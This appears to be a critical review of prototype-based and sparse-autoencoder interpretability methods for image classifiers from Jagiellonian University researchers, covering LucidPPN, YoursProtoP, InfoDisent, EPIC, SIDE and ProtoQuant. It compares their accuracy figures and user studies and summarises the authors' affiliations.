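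The first branch receives the photograph in greyscale and learns shape and texture. The second receives a version shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it can use colour but not shape. For every class and every part of the object, each branch produces a map of match scores between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two maps cell by cell, takes the highest product for each part and averages over the parts. If a bird's head matches a species at 0.9 in shape and 0.2 in colour, the product is only 0.18, and the user can see that the low colour score is the reason.

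LucidPPN also makes classes easier to compare by matching their prototypes to the same parts. The first prototype of every species might be the head, for example, and the second the belly. During training, a rough map of the parts comes from PDiscoNet, an existing method that learns to divide objects into parts from class labels alone. As in PIP-Net, each prototype is an output of the network and is illustrated by the training patches that activate it most, so there is no projection. The display combines five grey patches, a colour bar and five coloured patches.

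| Model | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 95.0% |

Pach and colleagues report the best accuracy among prototype networks on cars and flowers. But their comparison omits TesNet, which scored one point higher on cars in the tests published with ProtoPool.

LucidPPN's accuracy comes mostly from the grey branch, which identified 80.4 per cent of the birds on its own. Adding colour raised this to 81.8. Colour made no difference on the cars, which makes sense because the same model comes in many colours. When Pach and his co-authors randomly shifted the hues of the bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 53.0 per cent and LucidPPN's from 81.9 to 71.7. Colour plays a small role in LucidPPN partly because the grey branch is trained to classify as well as it can alone. The separation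 of colour is also incomplete, since a dark belly still looks different from a pale one in a grey picture.

For the user study, 60 online workers each answered ten questions, half of them with explanations from LucidPPN and half with explanations from PIP-Net. They saw the evidence for a network's two most probable species, without the scores, and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 67.9 per cent of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0 per cent with PIP-Net, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This is modest support for LucidPPN, since the p-value for the difference was 0.044 on a one-sided test and would have been about 0.09 on a two-sided test. The networks also differ in whether their prototypes correspond to the same parts across classes, so the study doesn't show that the gain comes from colour alone.

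### Letting users correct a prototype

LucidPPN fixes in advance which properties to separate, while a later Kraków paper, *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), lets the user choose. Rymarczyk and Zieliński are among its co-authors, but Sacha and Pach are not. Its method, YoursProtoP, starts from PIP-Net prototypes that mix several things, such as a bird's head and its wing. The user sorts the patches of such a prototype into concept A and concept B. YoursProtoP then trains a separate copy of the prototype on each group, keeping nearly all of the network frozen.

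In the study, 54 people examined prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars or pets, 18 for each. They judged 92 per cent of the prototypes inconsistent for birds, 86 per cent for cars and 71 per cent for pets. After the split, they rated 88, 84 and 80 per cent of the new prototypes as more consistent. On the birds, automatically splitting ten prototypes left accuracy at 84.3 per cent and raised purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90.

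These figures cover only the ten most mixed prototypes in each study, as picked by an algorithm. The participants were also judging splits they had just asked for, and there was no comparison group. For the pets, they agreed with one another on only half of the labels, which Michalski and colleagues attribute to prototypes that mixed more than two concepts. This disagreement is an argument for personal prototypes, but it also means one user's corrected explanation may not suit another. On FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

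### Where Sacha and Pach went

Sacha's staff page at Jagiellonian University, *mgr Mikołaj Sacha*, lists a master's degree and two publications, ProtoSeg and the misalignment benchmark. He also published a chemistry paper in 2023, the same year as the preprint and ProtoSeg. *Molecule-Edit Templates for Efficient and Accurate Retrosynthesis Prediction* (Sacha, Sadowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts which simpler molecules a chemist could combine to make a given target. The model saves computation by using reaction patterns reduced to the essential changes in the molecule.

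Molecule.one, a company that plans chemical syntheses with software, lists Sacha's co-author Stanisław Jastrzębski as its chief technology officer and another co-author, Michał Sadowski, as its machine learning lead. Co-authorship alone doesn't establish that Sacha worked there too, and his present post is unclear.

Pach took his bachelor's and master's degrees in Kraków, where he worked with GMUM, and is now a doctoral researcher at the Technical University of Munich. He has also interned at Amazon and G-Research. His co-authors since the move include Zeynep Akata and Serge Belongie. He already knew Akata's work, because LucidPPN gets its object parts from PDiscoNet, a method she helped create.

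### Sparse autoencoders

In Munich, Pach turned to networks that were not designed to be interpretable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) study CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. A single neuron in CLIP may respond to both mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that encodes CLIP's internal vector for an image using only a few of its many neurons, then reconstructs the original vector from them. In the main experiments, about 20 neurons were active at a time. Limiting the number of active neurons encourages each one to stand for one thing.

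To measure this, Pach and his co-authors introduced the monosemanticity score. A second network, DINOv2, rates how similar each pair of images is, and the score averages these ratings, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the neuron:

score = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ, summed over all pairs of different images

Here aₙ is the neuron's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. Suppose a neuron's activations on three images are 1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the first two images have a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.1, the score is 0.76, because the strongly activating pair dominates. (The preprint prints the formula with the number of pairs as the divisor, but a neuron that rarely fires would then score near zero, which doesn't fit the published results.)

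The best neuron in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01. In an autoencoder with the same number of neurons, the best scored 0.82, and about 90 per cent scored higher than the original neurons. These clearer neurons, however, reproduced only part of the variation in CLIP's vectors, about 67 per cent with 20 neurons active and 31 per cent with one, so the explanation leaves out some of what CLIP represents.

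Because the score relies on another opaque network, Pach and his co-authors checked it against human judgement. Across 1,000 questions, 71 users chose which of two sets of 16 images looked more focused on one thing. Each question received three answers, and the majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two sets' scores were nearly equal and 94 per cent when they were furthest apart.

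The autoencoder can also change what a model does. The team attached it to LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. They showed LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a neuron for pencils, the poem became about pencils. Turning down a neuron for knives made LLaVA omit the knives from its description of a photograph.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues call interpretability and steerability "crucial to AI safety" and suggest that steering could make models ignore dangerous concepts. They did not test this on harmful requests or on a model trying to evade control, so their experiments support only the narrower claim that steering one neuron can add or remove an everyday object.

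LucidPPN and the autoencoder are both meant to make each unit a user inspects stand for one thing, and both papers report tests of this on people. But LucidPPN's explanation is part of its decision, whereas the autoencoder is a post-hoc tool that only approximates the network it explains. LucidPPN also separates colour by design, while the autoencoder learns its own concepts, which a person then has to name from the images. A high monosemanticity score means that those images are alike, but they could be alike in colour, shape or subject, and LucidPPN was meant to reduce that ambiguity.

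Pach has since returned to colour. One of his selected papers, *The Latent Color Subspace*, identifies a part of the image generator FLUX's internal representation that corresponds to hue, saturation and lightness, and uses it to control colours without further training.

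## Łukasz Struski and Jacek Tabor: prototype explanations for trained networks

A developer has to train ProtoPNet, ProtoPool or LucidPPN as a new network, so none of them can explain a classifier that a hospital or company already uses. Researchers tested them mostly on images of birds and cars. From 2024, Łukasz Struski and Jacek Tabor, who had co-written the ProtoPShare and ProtoPool papers, worked with younger colleagues on prototype explanations for networks that were already trained.

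Zieliński co-wrote *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 53 papers on networks with prototypical parts and collects the weaknesses that researchers in the field report. Many prototypes are redundant, some show only background, and users often cannot tell why a patch matched. Training takes several stages and careful tuning, and two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes. Researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation and seldom test one on domain experts. They have also done little work with these models outside fine-grained image recognition, such as telling bird species apart. The number of papers fell in 2024 and 2025, and Elhadri and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of these problems may be one reason.

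### InfoDisent: a new head on a frozen network

In *InfoDisent*, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) freeze a pretrained backbone and train only a new head, the last part of the network, which turns features into a class. The backbone produces a grid of feature vectors. Channel 1 consists of the first number in every vector, channel 2 of the second, and so on. In an ordinary network, a channel tends to mix several visual features, so the images that activate it most may have little in common.

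In one of the paper's examples, the input is a photograph of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, and the backbone is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The transformer outputs vectors of 768 numbers. InfoDisent multiplies each vector by a learned matrix U, which rotates the vectors without changing their lengths or the distances between them. After the rotation, each channel is a mixture of the original ones.

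The head then reduces each channel to one number. An ordinary convolutional network would take the channel's average over the grid, but InfoDisent uses only the two extremes:

pooled value = max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K))

K is the channel, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If a channel has the values 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, the pooled value is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the average is 0.7. A channel can therefore affect the decision through at most two places in the image, which favors channels that each respond to one thing during training.

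Finally, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the head multiplies the 768 pooled values by weights that cannot be negative and adds up the results. For the mushroom, the explanation shows five important channels (569, 728, 552, 297 and 311), each with a box on the photograph and the training images that activate it most. The network doesn't name the channels, but Struski and colleagues interpret the five as a hat, a white leg, a reddish shine, a strawberry texture and mossy ground. The mossy ground suggests that the classifier also uses the mushroom's surroundings.

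InfoDisent brought prototypes to ImageNet, but its accuracy there depends heavily on the backbone. It reached 83.3 per cent with MaxViT, against 83.4 for the original network, and 79.2 with the transformer ViT-B/16, against 81.1. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 67.8 per cent, so the paper's claim that InfoDisent matches the original networks is overstated. On cropped photographs with ResNet-34, InfoDisent outperformed ProtoPool, scoring 83.5 per cent against 80.3 on birds and 92.8 against 89.3 on cars. But on uncropped bird photographs with ResNet-50, it scored 79.5 per cent, below ProtoPNet (84.8) and TesNet (87.3).

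### EPIC: the same decisions in different channels

InfoDisent explains a new classifier, because its head replaces the original one. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, wanted to explain a network without altering any of its decisions. EPIC also multiplies the feature vectors by a matrix U, but it keeps the original averaging and cancels U in the last layer. If v is the list of channel averages and A contains the original weights, the new class scores are:

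(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = Av

Suppose a network has two channels with averages of 2 and 1, and a class gives them weights of 1 and 3. The class score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If U replaces the channels with their sum and their difference, the averages become 3 and 1 and the weights become 2 and −1. The score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1, which is still 5. The new weights cancel the effect of U because averaging the vectors and then multiplying by U gives the same result as multiplying first. InfoDisent's pooling lacks this property, so its decisions can change.

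EPIC chooses U to maximise what Borycki and colleagues call purity:

purity = pₖ / ‖p‖

Here p is the feature vector at the place where channel k is strongest, and pₖ is that channel's value there. If p is (4, 3), the first channel's purity is 0.8, and if p is (5, 0), it is 1. This measure differs from the purity reported for YoursProtoP. Only U changes during training, which starts with the 100 images that activate each channel most and narrows them to five over 20 passes. Training on ImageNet can take 16 hours on one graphics card.

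EPIC has the same accuracy as the original network by construction, for example 80.8 per cent for ResNet-50. The method applies only to networks that end in averaging and a single linear layer. It also needs the training images, which someone using another company's network may not have. A later method, *ProDG* (2026), doesn't need them because it generates the prototype pictures from the frozen network, but the user no longer sees a patch of a real photograph, which was the original appeal of a prototype.

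### Do the explanations keep the strengths of self-explainable models?

Borycki and his co-authors describe EPIC as the first post-hoc method to fully replicate the "core explanatory power" of self-explainable models. The claim holds up well in one respect, because EPIC's channel contributions add up exactly to the network's class score, apart from any constant term. Elhadri and colleagues, by contrast, write that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and never reach perfect faithfulness.

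However, EPIC shows the user only a few channels with the largest positive contributions to the sum. In the two-channel example, it could show the channel that added 6 and leave out the one that subtracted 1. It also ignores any channel whose average is negative, even if a negative weight turns that channel into evidence for the class.

The user studies are less favourable. For each dataset, 60 people answered 20 questions in each of two tests. In the first, as in the LucidPPN study, they guessed which of two classes the model had chosen. In the second, they saw one explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The results below are for birds. The figures for ProtoPNet, LucidPPN and Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, come from earlier studies with other participants.

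| Explanation | Guessed the model's choice | Recognised correct predictions | Recognised wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 55.0% | 61.1% | 29.4% |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | 72.4% | 32.8% |

EPIC did worse than InfoDisent in all three columns and worse than Grad-CAM in both columns where they can be compared. On ImageNet, people also guessed the model's choice less often with EPIC (56.8 per cent) than with InfoDisent (59.3). People using EPIC accepted about 70 per cent of the wrong bird predictions. Differences between the studies could explain some of the gap between EPIC and Grad-CAM, but these results do not support the idea that EPIC conveys as much as a self-explainable model.

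A deeper objection is that the network EPIC explains never learned to reason by prototypes. Every invertible matrix U leaves the predictions unchanged, so many sets of channels explain the same score exactly. In the example, a score of 5 can come from the original two channels or from their sum and difference. EPIC picks the set with high purity, but nothing in the network's decisions singles out that set. *DGPExplainer* (2026), a paper on explaining networks that process changing graphs, raises the general concern that post-hoc prototypes may be artefacts of the extraction method.

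ProtoPNet has this problem too, since its prototypes come from an opaque backbone, but its decisions depend on those prototypes, and replacing them would normally change the class scores. InfoDisent falls between ProtoPNet and EPIC. Its head classifies using the channels it displays, along with many it doesn't, but the resulting classifier may disagree with the network the user wanted to understand. EPIC is therefore most useful for inspecting a network that can't be replaced, and its prototypes are better treated as hypotheses about what the network uses.

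### SIDE: fewer prototypes for each decision

In the mushroom example, InfoDisent shows five channels, but all 768 can contribute to the decision. In *SIDE*, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) found that InfoDisent's top four channels accounted for only 30 per cent of the class score for another ImageNet photograph. Their method bases the decision on fewer channels.

SIDE first expands the backbone's channels, for example from 768 to 2,048, to provide enough candidates for 1,000 classes. During training, a connection between a prototype and a class is permanently removed once its weight reaches zero. A pruning step then keeps only the strongest connections, an average of ten per class in the main ImageNet version. Further training recovers the accuracy lost in pruning.

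SIDE also replaces softmax, which makes the class probabilities sum to 1, with a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class. For a photograph of a rock python, SIDE gave substantial scores to several kinds of snake, whereas InfoDisent gave nearly all the probability to one. However, the last training stage penalises wrong classes that score above 0.5. This shortens the explanation, since the user has to inspect the prototypes of only one class, but it also partly hides the ambiguity that separate scores were meant to reveal.

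The ImageNet results below use the SwinV2-S backbone, which reaches 83.4 per cent alone, and the bird results use ResNet-50, which reaches 83.2.

| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Prototypes per decision | Accuracy, birds | Prototypes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 81.4% | 768 | 83.0% | 2,048 |
| SIDE | 82.6% | 8.6 | 82.7% | 6.3 |
| PIP-Net | – | – | 82.0% | 12 |
| ProtoTree | – | – | 82.2% | 8.3 |

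The reduction on ImageNet is about 99 per cent, more than the 90 per cent that Dubovik and colleagues claim. But the count for InfoDisent includes every channel, however weak. In the photograph they examined, only 21 of InfoDisent's channels had an activation above 0.2, and SIDE used four. By that count, SIDE still shortened the explanation considerably, by about 80 per cent.

Even a short explanation can include a prototype that mixes unrelated objects. One prototype in SIDE's explanation of the class "picket fence" responds to both thick pillars and mushroom stems. On FunnyBirds, the benchmark of synthetic birds, SIDE beat InfoDisent on correctness and completeness and matched it on how well explanations distinguish between classes. These measures are automatic, so they don't show whether people understand SIDE's shorter explanations better.

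### ProtoQuant: a fixed vocabulary of features

Janusz and colleagues object that the prototypes of InfoDisent and EPIC need not correspond to real training patches. Their alternative, ProtoQuant, also freezes the backbone but builds a codebook, a finite list of vectors that serve as prototypes. The first training stage, which uses no class labels, assigns every feature vector to its nearest code and moves each code towards the vectors assigned to it.

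In the second stage, a new head learns to classify images from the codes. At each place in the image, the codes compete for a share of the match:

share of code m = exp(cos(z, cₘ)/α) / Σ exp(cos(z, cⱼ)/α), summed over all codes j

Here z is the feature vector at that place, cₘ is the code, cos is the cosine similarity and α is 0.1. A code with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 20 times the share of a code with 0.6. (The preprint multiplies by α instead of dividing, but that would give all codes nearly equal shares.) For each class, the head multiplies each code's highest share in the image by a non-negative weight and adds up the results.

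| Backbone | Original network, ImageNet | InfoDisent | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoQuant's gain over InfoDisent is large for ResNet-50 and small for the other two backbones. On birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.6 per cent with the ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ahead of PIP-Net (84.3), InfoDisent (84.1) and LucidPPN (81.5).

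ProtoQuant has a clearer advantage on Sacha's misalignment benchmark, which alters the pixels outside a prototype's box. InfoDisent's strongest prototype barely moved or weakened, but an average of 13.7 prototypes from other classes overtook it, and accuracy fell from 83.7 to 67.2 per cent. A model's predictions can therefore change even when the box stays almost in place. With a transformer backbone, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 84.9 per cent, although its boxes shifted by 20 per cent.

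ProtoQuant's prototypes are less closely tied to real images than ProtoPNet's. The training loss pulls a code towards the average of many feature vectors, and that average may not match any single patch. Fewer than half of a typical prototype's patches showed the same bird part, a share similar to ProtoPNet's.

Compact explanations also require extra training. With 3,000 codes, ProtoQuant identified 87.8 per cent of the birds, but keeping only the ten strongest codes per species cut this to 67.2 per cent. Fine-tuning after pruning raised it to 86.1 per cent.

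### Authors and current posts

Struski and Tabor co-wrote InfoDisent, EPIC and SIDE without Zieliński. Zieliński co-wrote ProtoQuant without them, and his First Team grant paid for the work. Rymarczyk has worked with both sides, as a co-author of InfoDisent, SIDE and ProtoQuant. The author lists show a division of work, but the two sides have not stopped collaborating. Tabor and Zieliński both co-wrote LucidPPN, which appeared at a conference in 2025.

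Struski and Tabor began working together before the prototype research. The first papers in Struski's publication list, Jagiellonian University's *dr hab. Łukasz Struski, prof. UJ*, are on dynamical systems, date from 2012 and 2014, and also appear in Tabor's list. Struski completed his doctorate in 2014 and is now a university professor in the Department of Applied Mathematics in Kraków. From 2021 to 2025 he led a grant on sparse and discrete representations, which are closely related to InfoDisent's pooling.

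Tabor belongs to Jagiellonian University's Department of Machine Learning, according to the university's page *prof. dr hab. Jacek Tabor*. He is also a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI, whose staff page, *our team*, lists interpretability as one of his subjects. Przemysław Biecek, who directs the centre, and Hubert Baniecki, who works there, are the two critics who replaced bird prototypes with pictures of cars. In the 2026 conference version of EPIC, Borycki and colleagues also list Tabor and Struski at Prometheus MedTech.AI.

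Viktar Dubovik's only documented affiliation is the Jagiellonian University, where a National Science Centre (NCN) grant supported his work on SIDE. Piotr Borycki is at the university's doctoral school and leads his own NCN grant. The grant's public summary, *Explanation of Pre-Trained deep learning models via Prototypes*, proposes new methods that work with AI systems already in use and give explanations similar to those of prototype networks.
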